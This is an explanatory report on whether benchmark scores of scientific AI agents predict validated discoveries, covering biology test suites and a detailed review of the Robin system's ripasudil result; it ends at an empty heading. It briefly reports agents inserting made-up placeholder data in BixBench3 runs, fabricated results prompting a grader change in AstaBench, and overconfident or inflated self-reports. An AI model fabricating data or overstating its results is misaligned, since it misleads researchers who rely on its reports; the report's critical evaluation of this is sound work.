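# Do the test scores of scientific AI agents predict real research contributions?

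## What would it mean for a test score to predict a research contribution?

A scientific agent is an AI system, built around a language model, that takes many actions to carry out steps of research, such as searching the literature, running code on data, proposing experiments and reporting results. Developers measure these agents on test suites, which are fixed sets of research-like tasks with a grading rule, and scores on several suites have risen quickly. Some developers have also announced discoveries, among them FutureHouse with a system called Robin and Edison Scientific with one called Kosmos. Deciding whether the scores predict such discoveries requires some agreement on what receives the score, what the grader looks at, what counts as a contribution and how firmly someone has to confirm it.

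### The agent and its parts

The language model inside an agent is its base model. On its own, it only takes in text or images and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, lets it act. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe the basic scaffold as a loop that formats a prompt, passes the model's request to a tool, adds the tool's output to the conversation and calls the model again until a stopping condition holds. Many scaffolds do more. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, list the recurring parts: literature retrieval, code execution, several agents with separate roles (usually including a critic), repeated revision in response to the critic, a memory or shared notebook and, in a minority of systems, control of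 laboratory hardware.

Suppose a researcher gives an agent measurements of gene activity from healthy and diseased tissue and asks for a possible drug target. The base model writes a search query, and the scaffold runs it and returns papers. The model drafts several hypotheses from the papers, and a critic ranks them. The model then writes code to test the leading hypothesis on the data, fixes the code when it crashes, and gets a result. It proposes a laboratory experiment, and people run it and give the new measurements to the agent, which revises or drops the hypothesis. Robin (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) combines literature-search agents and data-analysis agents in a cycle of this sort.

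*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires little of the research cycle to run without a person. The system, and not a human, need only select the next action within at least one stage of research. A person may still choose the problem, supply the data and define success, and Bisht and colleagues point out that people did all of this in the prominent cases they review, including Robin.

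A test score measures the whole system, base model and scaffold together. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at one fixed setting, on 39 tasks that require an agent to get a published paper's code working again. It passed 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but 51.3% in another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, however, passed 100% in CORE-Agent and only 82.1% in a third scaffold, OpenCode, so CORE-Agent isn't simply worse software.

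Ríos-García and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. The base model's reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate diagnostic questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, both fairly plain loops, so the scaffold had little room to make a difference, and the two results seem compatible. If a developer tests a model in one scaffold and makes discoveries with it in another, the test score and the discoveries come from different systems.

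### Four kinds of test

Closed-answer tests supply data and a question with one correct answer. BixBench, a suite of short data-analysis tasks in biology, is broadly of this type. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder example, GeneBench-Pro, which has 129 problems on simulated and possibly faulty genetic data. Each problem takes between 3 and 13 dependent statistical decisions to reach a target estimate. Grading is easy and leaves little room for dispute, but it requires a reference answer, which is an answer or data product that the test's makers accept as correct before any agent starts.

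Reproduction tests such as BixBench3 take the reference answer from a published study. The agent receives the study's raw data, a research objective and guidance on methods, and has to regenerate the study's data tables. A program then compares each table with the published one. A table passes at a similarity of 0.80, the level at which domain experts judged that the main biological interpretation survives. The best of 13 models scored 0.48 across 20 tasks. Koch and colleagues prescribe the methods because a scientifically valid alternative could otherwise fail just for differing from the published analysis. They acknowledge that the test therefore cannot show whether an agent would pick a question or an analysis worth pursuing. Any mistakes in the original papers also carry over into the reference answers.

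Tests set in simulated worlds require the agent to make choices. Each of the 120 tasks in *DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024) requires it to form hypotheses, run experiments in a virtual environment, analyse the results and act on the conclusion. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) lists several similar tests in which agents probe simulated physical systems. One of them uses laws of physics that differ from ours, so recalling a textbook should not be enough. The builder of a simulated world knows exactly what is true in it, but the world is only as rich as its builder made it, and the agent's discoveries there are new only to the agent.

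Rubric tests ask for an open-ended answer or report, and a judge awards points against a list of criteria. Each research question in *FrontierScience* (2026) carries ten points, which cover intermediate steps as well as the final answer. A language model grades the answers, and seven points count as success. It is hard to decide how closely such a rubric should follow a known result. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) argues that a strict answer key penalises meaningful departures from the original study, while grading without any reference result cannot distinguish progress from plausible but unsupported claims. As a compromise, it uses a rubric that experts build from a hidden published paper, and gives scores above 50 to reports whose evidence surpasses the paper's.

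These kinds of test overlap. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) places the agent in a simulated laboratory and grades its report with a rubric, which has separate items for stating the right conclusion and for basing it on evidence gathered in that run. The evidence items matter because an agent can get the right answer by guessing or from memory.

In nearly all of these tests, someone already has a good answer before the agent begins, which is not the case in real research. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) reports that most suites for scientific agents build the task, data and rubric around a hidden target study. It is an explicitly exploratory attempt to test agents without a custom answer key.

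### What counts as a contribution

From here on, a research contribution means a claim that is new, true and useful. These three conditions adapt a standard for predicted materials from *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, in which the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) say that a prediction should be novel, credible and of some evident use. They applied this standard to GNoME, a Google system (not a language-model agent) that had proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. They drew ten at random from the 384,870 that Google's researchers listed as stable, and could match all ten to structure types already on record. Over 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements too scarce for practical materials. Even if the stability calculation for such a compound is correct, the compound contributes very little. In GNoME's favor,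 Bisht and colleagues note that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time Google's paper appeared.

Showing that a claim is true usually takes the most work. Ding and colleagues explain that a finished manuscript is not yet a discovery, because its claim may rest on a weak baseline, a run nobody can repeat, an invented citation, or one result picked from many attempts. Different checks catch different faults, and the checks can be grouped into rough levels by how strongly they confirm a claim.

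1. **Analysis rerun.** Someone runs the same code on the same data and gets the same result. This exposes invented numbers and broken code. It cannot expose misleading data.
2. **Support in independent data.** The claim holds in data that played no part in producing it, for instance in a second group of patients. A chance pattern in the first dataset will usually fail here.
3. **Laboratory experiment.** Someone intervenes, by adding the drug or synthesising the compound, and the predicted effect follows.
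4. **Replication by another group.** A separate team collects its own data on the same question and reaches a consistent answer, which makes a quirk of one laboratory an unlikely explanation.
5. **Use in practice.** Other people rely on the finding, in a treatment, a device or further research.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls the rerun "reproducibility" and uses "replicability" only for consistent results across studies that each obtain their own data. Library Carpentry's *Overview of Scientific Reproducibility* reprints both definitions. Replicability in this sense requires new data but not new people, so a team could replicate its own work. The fourth level requires both new data and new people.

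The order is only approximate. A test in independent data by outsiders may deserve more trust than a bench experiment by the developer, and in mathematics a proof assistant can check a formal proof mechanically, which is a shortcut biology lacks. Each mention of a "validated finding" will therefore name the check, which must come from people other than the system that made the claim. Confirmation also doesn't establish that a finding is new or useful, since five groups can replicate something that specialists have known for decades.

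### Two kinds of validity

Scientific ability is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. A test has construct validity to the extent that its score is evidence of the ability it claims to measure. It has predictive validity if its score forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat prediction as one aspect of construct validity. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity in this broad sense. Separating construct validity from predictive validity is more useful here, because a test can have either without the other.

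Among tests for humans, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an example of construct validity without prediction of research output. It tests reasoning and writing, and many American graduate schools have used it for admission. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, followed doctoral students at Vanderbilt University. Scores predicted first-semester grades moderately well, which is some evidence that the test measures the academic skills it is meant to. But scores did not predict research output, and the quantitative score explained none of the variation in first-author papers (R² = 0.00).

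*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* raises a serious objection to that result. A selective programme has already screened its students for reasoning, so the study compares only strong candidates and cannot show how weak ones would have fared. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, answer it with data from a Vanderbilt programme that ignored GRE scores at admission. Its students ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and their scores still showed no association with success in the doctorate. That is a good reply, though it comes from one university. Either way, the objection also applies to agents. The five best agents in Nadgir and colleagues' code-reproduction test scored between 97.4% and 100%, and differences that small could hardly predict anything.

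Undergraduate grades in the same Vanderbilt data come close to the reverse case, in which a score predicts research success without measuring research ability. Average course marks are a poor measure of the ability to do original research, since coursework seldom calls for any. Yet students whose average was one standard deviation higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the doctorate. The effect is small, and finishing a doctorate is not the same as discovering something. Similarly, a test suite that quizzed agents on laboratory trivia might predict discoveries because well-funded developers do well at both, but it would probably stop predicting them once developers began training for the quiz.

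### From validity to calibration

Predictive validity can be as weak as a tendency for higher-scoring systems to do better. Someone deciding whether to spend laboratory time on an agent's proposals needs a number. Calibration, as the term applies here, is a known relation between score and success:

P(finding validated at level *L* | test score, field, budget, human help)

The quantity to estimate is the probability that a finding passes a stated check, given the system's score, the field of research, the money and computing time spent, and how much people contributed. Estimating it requires counting every claim the system produced under those conditions, including the failures. The table uses invented numbers to show what a calibration might look like. In this example, three systems have equal budgets, each cell covers 100 claims, and a claim passes if independent data support it.

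| System (invented) | Test score | Genetics, agent alone: validated | Genetics, after an expert discards weak claims: validated | Materials, agent alone: validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| B | 60% | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| C | 80% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

In genetics, when the agents work alone, the yield doubles as the score rises from 60% to 80%. Having an expert filter the claims removes most of that advantage, and system B with the expert does as well as system C without. The 100 claims in that column are those the expert accepted, so a full account would also count the rejected claims and the expert's hours. In materials, the score has no visible relationship to the yield. The difference between 4 and 5 is noise, since 5 out of 100 claims is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. A calibration based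 on one column would therefore give misleading predictions for another.

Machine-learning researchers more often use "calibration" to mean the match between an agent's stated confidence in a single answer and how often such answers are right. Nadgir and colleagues also measured this, by asking five agents after each task how confident they were of success. The agents passed 93% of runs but reported a mean confidence of 32.1%, and none did better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. So an agent can score high on a test even when its self-assessment is nearly useless. Good calibration in this sense doesn't make a test score informative either. If system B in the table attached a confidence of 5% to every materials claim, its average confidence would match its record exactly, but its test score would still be no help in predicting what it could find in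 that field.

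## How far have scores on scientific tests risen?

When the biology suite BixBench came out in 2025, frontier agents answered about a fifth of its questions correctly. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 80.5% for one of its models. Agents improved a great deal in that year, but the two scores probably exaggerate the improvement because researchers were also fixing the test during that time. Other suites have changed their questions or graders too, so a score means little without its date and a description of what the agent had to do.

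### BixBench and its faulty questions

In BixBench, an agent receives a real dataset and a question about it, writes code to analyse the data, and returns a short answer such as a number or the name of a gene. Depending on the question, the grader checks for an exact string, accepts any number within a range, or uses a language model to compare the answer with the reference answer. BixBench also has a multiple-choice version. Zhang reports in *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* that frontier agents originally scored about 17% to 21% on open answers.

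Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) helps to distinguish score gains due to better agents from those due to better questions. In February 2026 Phylo, the company that makes an agent called Biomni Lab, reported results for four agents on the full suite. Biomni Lab came first with 52.2%, and the other three scored around 40%. Phylo then examined the failures and found that some were real mistakes by the agents, such as mixing up genes whose activity had gone up with genes whose activity had gone down. Other failures came from questions too vague for anyone to reach the one accepted answer. One question did not say whether "benign" genetic variants should include "likely benign" ones. In a third group, the reference answer was wrong. Some reference analyses had run DESeq2, a program for comparing gene activity, on already normalised data, although the program expects raw counts.

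To remove these faults, Phylo sampled questions from the suite and reviewed them with domain experts. It dropped some questions, reworded others and corrected wrong reference answers. It kept questions with missing details if a competent expert should be able to fill them in. Phylo then ran the same four agents on the resulting set of fifty questions, BixBench-Verified-50.

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 | First score divided by second |
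|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 0.59 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 0.54 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 0.60 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 0.63 |

Scores rose by 23 to 37 percentage points although the agents stayed the same. If a fixed share of the original questions had no reachable answer, that would have lowered every agent's score by about the same factor, and the four factors in the last column are close together. They are consistent with roughly 40% of the questions in the full suite being unanswerable as written. This estimate is rough because the questions Phylo ended up with may also be easier. Phylo's own product gained the most points, but the order of the four agents did not change.

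On the old questions, scores rose from about 20% in 2025 to between 38.5% and 52.2% in February 2026, so better agents account for roughly 20 to 30 points of the rise. Cleaner questions then added about the same amount.

The 80.5% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also gives 74.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't state which set of questions it used or whether the answers were open or multiple-choice. If 40% of the original questions had no reachable answer, a score of 80.5% on open answers to the full set would be nearly impossible. OpenAI may well have used the cleaned questions or the multiple-choice format, in which case the popular comparison of 17% with 80.5% is between different versions of the test. The 6.5-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is more reliable, since OpenAI presumably tested both models in the same way.

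Agents kept improving on the cleaned set. In an April 2026 preprint, Zhang tested three agent configurations with the same prompts and grading. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 answered 42 of the 50 questions, GPT-5.4 44 and GPT-5.5 49. All three had a library of "skills", which are packaged instructions for using scientific software, but only GPT-5.5 had a second such library and web access. Most of the other two agents' failures occurred where they lacked a database or a program, so some of GPT-5.5's lead probably comes from its additional resources.

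Several companies claim similar results for their own products. K-Dense reports 45 correct answers out of 50 for its agent, K-Dense Web. Mirror Physics, in *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, reports 92.0% for its agent, Axon, but with multiple-choice grading and a majority vote over five attempts (89.2% without the vote). Fifty questions are too few to rank the systems, since a result of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

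The cleaned set still has flaws. GPT-5.5's only miss in Zhang's test was a question about which gene's activity correlates most strongly with how essential the gene is to a cell. The agent calculated the correlations correctly and named the gene CCND1. To get the reference answer, it had to know that a more negative number in this file means a more essential gene, and flip the sign. K-Dense lists a miss on what looks like the same question, where its agent also answered CCND1 and the answer key has CDKN1A. Another of its misses was an answer of 5.831 where the grader accepted only the exact string 5.81. Once agents score above 90%, their remaining errors may come as much from the wording of the questions as from the biology.

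### From single questions to whole studies

An agent spends minutes on a BixBench question. K-Dense's agent, for example, averaged about two. Each task in BixBench3, the reproduction test that Edison Scientific released in August 2026, covers the data analysis of a whole study. The twenty tasks require 138 data products in total, such as tables and lists of genome regions, with at least four per task.

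Koch and colleagues arrange the data products of each study as a dependency graph that links each product to the later ones that need it. One task comes from a study of how losing the gene *TCER-1* changes gene regulation in a roundworm. The agent starts from raw sequencing data and must analyse two kinds of RNA separately before it can combine the results to find genes whose regulation changed in a coordinated way. Across the suite, 56 products come directly from raw data (a table of read counts, for example), 44 need a second step (such as comparing gene activity between two conditions), and 38 need three or more steps.

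The agent works alone on a rented machine with 32 processors for up to 24 hours. It can run commands, write Python, edit files and request access to web pages. A language model screens these requests and blocks any page that might contain the answers, including the original paper. Runs averaged 6.8 hours, 695 model turns and $43, and the most expensive cost $525.

A program then grades each product by multiplying several measures of agreement with the original. For a table of gene activity, it multiplies the match between the rows (genes), the match between the columns (samples) and the agreement between the values. An agent with 0.95, 0.95 and 0.88 on these would get about 0.79 and fail, because the pass mark is 0.80. Koch and colleagues set that mark by asking experts to rate 25 agent-made products from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or higher meant that any differences from the original didn't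 matter to the main interpretation, and the products rated that highly had a mean score of 0.80 from the program. Some of them presumably scored below that mean, so the test probably fails some products that an expert would accept.

The reference answers also have a weakness. Koch and colleagues list twenty source studies, and sixteen have identifiers that point to bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review.

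At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 0.48, which is the average share of a task's products that passed. On 30 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the Koch and colleagues leaderboard with 0.523. The gain of 0.043 is equivalent to a little less than one extra task out of twenty. The leaderboard ranks models, which all ran in the same simple scaffold in the launch tests, and it doesn't include Edison's own Kosmos.

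Long chains of analysis are hard for agents, though pass rates did not fall at every step. Averaged over the 13 models tested at launch, the pass rate was 0.30 for products made directly from raw data, 0.44 for those at the second step and 0.24 for those at the third step or beyond. The launch post by Koch and colleagues mentions only the first and last of these figures and describes a general decline. The higher pass rate at the second step is odd because that step depends on the first. Perhaps a comparison between two conditions can come out right even when the underlying table of counts differs too much from the original to pass. Data size had a clearer effect, with models averaging 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data and 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 GB.

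Many low scores come from agents that never finished. Koch and colleagues had a language model label what went wrong in each run. In the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, agents gave up early about twice as often as they did overall and repeated the same failing step about 2.2 times as often. Some filled gaps with made-up placeholder data. In the highest-scoring quarter, only one of 65 runs ended early.

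Some newer or larger models also ranked below older or smaller ones. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 0.406, below its older model Opus 4.8 at 0.460. Koch and colleagues trace this to three tasks on which Opus 5 put some of its output in the wrong format. A researcher would fix that in minutes, but the grader gives an unreadable file a zero. A difference of a few hundredths on this suite is therefore not good evidence of a difference in scientific skill. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.364 at about $8 per task, while Anthropic's larger Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.153 at about $88.

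### Questions with answers that don't depend on an analyst

Both BixBench suites inherit the judgement of whoever did the original analysis. Two newer suites avoid this in different ways.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions about facts that experimenters controlled or confirmed separately. For example, an agent might have to work out from gene-activity data which gene someone had switched off, or identify the virus in a patient whose infection had been confirmed by a laboratory test. Only the final answer is graded, so the agent can use any method. Question writers also had to show that the data contained the signal needed to answer each question.

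This design permits questions that people can't answer. Anthropic asked up to five experts to try each question. Seventy-six were solved by at least one expert. After Anthropic removed four broken questions, 23 remained that no expert had solved. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 30% on these 23.

That is an impressive result, but the successes on the hard questions were not very repeatable. Each model tried each question five times. Of the easier questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. Of the hard questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. (Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview carry out this analysis.) A test's grader can use the answer key to pick out the correct attempt, but a researcher with an unsolved problem would have five conflicting answers and no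 answer key to check them against.

Vals AI, an outside tester, reports current scores for 30 models in *BioMysteryBench* (2026). It ran each model three times in the same scaffold, and on 5 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 60.0%, and its successor Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.3%. Both answered the same questions in the same scaffold, so this is fairly clean evidence that the base models improved within a year. Opus 5 did very poorly on BixBench3 but tied for third place here with 79.3%, which supports the view that formatting lowered its BixBench3 score.

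These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Vals AI's error counts imply that it used 90 questions instead of 99. It also combines easy and hard questions in one score and counts a refusal on safety grounds as a failure. Vals AI found that most models usually answered confidently when they were wrong.

OpenAI researchers Li and Ho (2026) simulated the data in *GeneBench-Pro* to avoid disputed answers. They argue that real data often allow several defensible analyses at each step, so in a long problem an agent will eventually make a reasonable choice that the answer key doesn't allow. A test can look hard for that reason alone. With simulated data, they can check that reasonable variations in the analysis lead to the same answer and that tempting mistakes lead to different ones.

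One problem concerns screening for an inherited disease. The agent receives five tables and has to estimate a couple's risk of having an affected child after one partner tests negative. The assay misses a particular deletion more often in people of African ancestry, so the agent must estimate its accuracy separately by ancestry. Some signals only look like the deletion. Only some of the potential partners have test results, but the estimate must cover all of them. An agent that overlooks any of this gets a plausible but wrong number. Grading is all or nothing, with a small tolerance for numerical differences.

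Simulation didn't prevent errors by the test's makers. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two as beyond repair. In another problem, the reference solution did not correctly implement the statistical method the problem was meant to cover, so an agent with a correct answer could have failed. The simulator for yet another problem had a faulty formula. Li and Ho corrected the problems they kept, but 47 of the final 129 had no outside review.

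| Model | GeneBench-Pro, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% |

OpenAI both created this test and reported these results, though it has given 50 of the problems to a testing company, Artificial Analysis, for independent use. The scores depend heavily on how long the model is allowed to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7% with reasoning switched off and 28.7% at the highest setting. The scores also depend on the version of the test. In April, OpenAI reported 25.0% for GPT-5.5 on the original GeneBench, about twice what the same model scored on the harder Pro version. Similarly, BixBench scores rose when Phylo repaired the questions, with no change in the model.

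By September the top score had risen again. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 37.1% for Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The June paper gave Sol 28.7%, so something in the test or the settings had changed. The fair estimate of Astra's gain is therefore the 4.8 points between the two September scores, rather than the 8.4 points between Astra's score and Sol's June score.

### Broader suites and simulated worlds

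AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers more of the research process than the biology suites. It has more than 2,400 problems in four categories: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying a project from an idea to a written report. The top score rose from about 53% in August 2025 to 58.0%, achieved by Opus 4.7, in Ai2's *AstaBench update* of 30 April 2026.

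The top score rose five points in eight months, more slowly than on the other suites, but this understates how much the base models improved. The 2025 leader, Asta v0, was a system that Ai2 had built for such work, and it passes each task to a specialised agent. The newer models overtook it while running in a plain loop. The gains were large in coding and in complete projects, and moderate in data analysis and literature. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 2.7 points but cost about 62% more per problem.

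Agents still did worst on complete projects. In August 2025 the best agent got every step right in only 3% of the hardest complete projects, although it often got 60% to 70% of the steps right. These figures are consistent, because an agent with an independent 70% chance of getting each of ten steps right would get all ten right about 3% of the time. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 led the newly tested models in the other three categories but did worse than Opus 4.7 on complete projects. A Claude model grades that category, which might favour another Claude model. Ai2 also had to replace its old grader with one that catches fabricated results more reliably, and it regraded the earlier entries to keep the comparison fair.

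Ai2 also made two older suites set in simulated worlds and reviews their history in *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery*. One of them, ScienceWorld (2022), consists of primary-school-level experiments in a world described in text. For example, the agent may have to measure the boiling point of an unknown substance with a thermometer and a stove, rather than recall the boiling point of water. In 2022, models that did very well on written science exams scored below 10% on ScienceWorld. By early 2025, the best models scored in the low 80s.

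DiscoveryWorld (2024) is harder. Its tasks take place in a fictional space colony, where the agent might have to find the cause of an outbreak of illness or the equation that governs an invented reactor. An agent can't look up the answer, and each version of a task changes the data and the solution. The grader separately scores whether the agent completed the task, whether it took the relevant scientific steps, and whether it can state what it discovered. Some of the best systems completed about 20% of the tasks at the two higher difficulty levels, while human scientists with advanced degrees completed about 70%.

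Both sets of scores are out of date. Ai2 published its review in April 2026, but the results come from systems about a year older. In the review, Peter Jansen, who led the work on both suites, could only guess how much newer agents would improve. The human score is still useful for comparison, since few of the other suites have one. Phylo offers a more recent comparison, on fifteen data-analysis tasks graded step by step. Senior scientists from pharmaceutical companies scored 68.5, Biomni Lab 65.0 and junior scientists 48.5. Phylo sells Biomni Lab, and the result is preliminary and based on very few tasks.

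### Which abilities improved

The best evidence that the rise is real comes from comparing systems on the same test. Newer systems do clearly better than older ones in comparisons of four agents on the original BixBench questions, successive Google models in Vals AI's runs, and successive OpenAI models on one edition of GeneBench-Pro. Koch and colleagues add that each step of a BixBench3 task is about as large as a whole BixBench task, and agents now carry out many such steps in a row, though even one was a challenge a year earlier.

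Most of this is skill at carrying out an analysis that someone else has specified. BixBench3 prescribes the methods, including the tools and filtering rules, but GeneBench-Pro leaves them to the agent, so its rising scores are evidence that agents are also getting better at choosing methods. In one GeneBench-Pro problem, patients start a drug at different times, partly because of a blood marker that the drug then changes. GPT-5.5 used a standard survival model, which gives a biased answer here. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the difficulty, excluded 818 patients who were already taking the drug, and reweighted the rest by how likely each was to start treatment. Li and Ho conclude from such cases that weaker models often notice the warning signs in the data too, but fail to change their analysis in response.

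So the newer agents are better at choosing a method as well as applying one. But these three tests don't measure whether an agent can choose a problem worth solving. GeneBench-Pro specifies the quantity to estimate, BioMysteryBench questions have answers that somebody already knows, and DiscoveryWorld tasks specify what to find out, even though agents design their own experiments.

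## What did Robin find, and how well is it confirmed?

Robin made some of the choices that these tests leave out. FutureHouse's researchers gave it the name of a disease, and it picked a biological process to target, a way of measuring that process in cells, and drugs to try. In May 2025 they announced that it had found a new candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a leading cause of blindness. Doctors in Japan already use the drug, ripasudil, for glaucoma. A year later *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026). FutureHouse's experiments support a modest effect of ripasudil on cells in a dish, but no one knows yet whether it helps the sight of people with dry AMD.

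### From a disease name to a list of drugs

Robin consists of three agents and the code that calls them. Crow searches the literature and writes short summaries, Falcon does the same but writes long ones, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code. OpenAI's o4-mini turns the summaries into hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the hypotheses with one another. In the 2025 preprint, Ghareeb and Chang explain that Robin almost always called its tools in the same order, so they later rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps.

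Dry AMD has few treatments. Retina Today's *Dry AMD Pipeline 2026* (2026) lists pegcetacoplan, which blocks part of the immune system, as approved in the United States, and many candidates as still in development. Robin first reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. Crow wrote a report on each mechanism, describing a cell experiment that could show whether a drug corrects it. Claude then compared the reports in pairs.

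The winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensitive cells. RPE cells swallow and digest the worn-out fragments that those cells shed, a process called phagocytosis. This ability declines with age, and further in people with AMD, so a drug that restores it might slow the disease.

Next, Crow reviewed about 400 papers, and Robin proposed 30 existing drugs that might increase phagocytosis. Falcon wrote a report on each one, and Claude again compared them in pairs. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and Claude judged a random 300 of them. A standard statistical method, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, turned the wins and losses into a ranking. It gives each drug a strength *s* and assumes that

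P(drug *i* beats drug *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

The strengths that best fit the 300 results determine the order, so beating a strong drug helps more than beating a weak one.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Claude's instructions for this ranking, using experts' choices between pairs of Robin's proposals. Claude's ranking matched the experts' fairly well. On average, 7.25 of its top ten proposals were also in theirs, more than twice as many as chance would give. But the experts' preferences weren't very stable. When shown the same pair again, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, compared with 88% for Claude. None of these figures shows that highly ranked drugs work better. To find that out, the researchers would have had to test some low-ranked drugs too.

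### The cell experiments

The researchers tested Robin's top five proposals: exendin-4, fingolimod, the protein MFGE8, a combination of AICAR and TUDCA, and Y-27632. Y-27632 blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

Robin had suggested feeding the RPE cells fragments of real light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used *E. coli* pHrodo beads because these were available. The beads glow only in acid, so they light up once a cell has swallowed them and moved them into its digestive compartment. They are an imperfect substitute because RPE cells may take in bacterial particles differently from how they take in the fragments they normally clear.

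For each test, the researchers grew ARPE-19 cells, a human RPE cell line. They added a drug, waited an hour, added the beads and waited three more hours. A flow cytometer measured how brightly each cell glowed. Control wells received only the solvent DMSO. Finch found that Y-27632 increased bead uptake, and a person who analysed the same data agreed. Robin then drew up a second list of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. Ripasudil, which blocks ROCK as Y-27632 does, increased uptake the most.

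The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch estimated that uptake was 7.5 times the level in control wells, while a human analyst estimated 1.75 times. Ghareeb and Chang describe the two methods as similar except that the analyst also removed background signal, which turned out to be minimal, so the gap remains unexplained. Robin can run Finch ten times on the same data and look for a consensus, which guards against random variation between runs but not against a mistake that most runs share.

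According to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026), the *Nature* paper reports a 1.89-fold increase. This figure could come from new data or a better analysis of the old data. Either way, it is close to the human analyst's figure, and Finch's original number now looks far too high.

There is less support for the claim that ripasudil works better than Y-27632. The researchers took their doses from earlier studies and chose the highest when they found several, so they tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20. Ghareeb and Chang acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses and longer exposure. They measured at least 4,000 cells per well, but their description of the methods doesn't give the number of wells per drug. The number of wells matters more than the number of cells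 because all the cells in a well share the same dose and handling errors.

It is also unclear how many drugs the researchers tried. The preprint describes five treatments in the first round and ten in the second. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), reports ten in the first round. The preprint's table of doses has 21 compounds, which would fit ten treatments in each round if AICAR and TUDCA count as one. Ripasudil would then be the best of about 20. Finch's instructions recommended a statistical test that corrects for comparing many drugs with one control, which reduces the risk of a false positive. But the best of 20 results is usually partly due to luck, so a repeat experiment would probably find a smaller effect.

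### The ABCA1 result

After the first round, Robin also suggested sequencing the RNA of cells treated with Y-27632 to see which genes had become more or less active. Finch compared six samples, some treated and some untreated. The activity of the gene *ABCA1* had tripled in the treated cells, with an adjusted p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸³. *ABCA1* carries the instructions for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of the cell. Other researchers had already identified a related gene, *ABCA4*, as a possible drug target in macular degeneration, so the rise in *ABCA1* is at least a plausible lead.

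A person's analysis of the same data gave similar results overall, and the p-value is so small that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these samples. The cause is less certain. Ghareeb and Chang point out that anything that makes cells swallow more might produce the same changes. They don't describe blocking *ABCA1* to see whether Y-27632 still worked. They sequenced cells treated with Y-27632 but not cells treated with ripasudil, so the claim that ripasudil raises *ABCA1* relies on the two drugs being similar.

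### KL001 and the tests in primary cells

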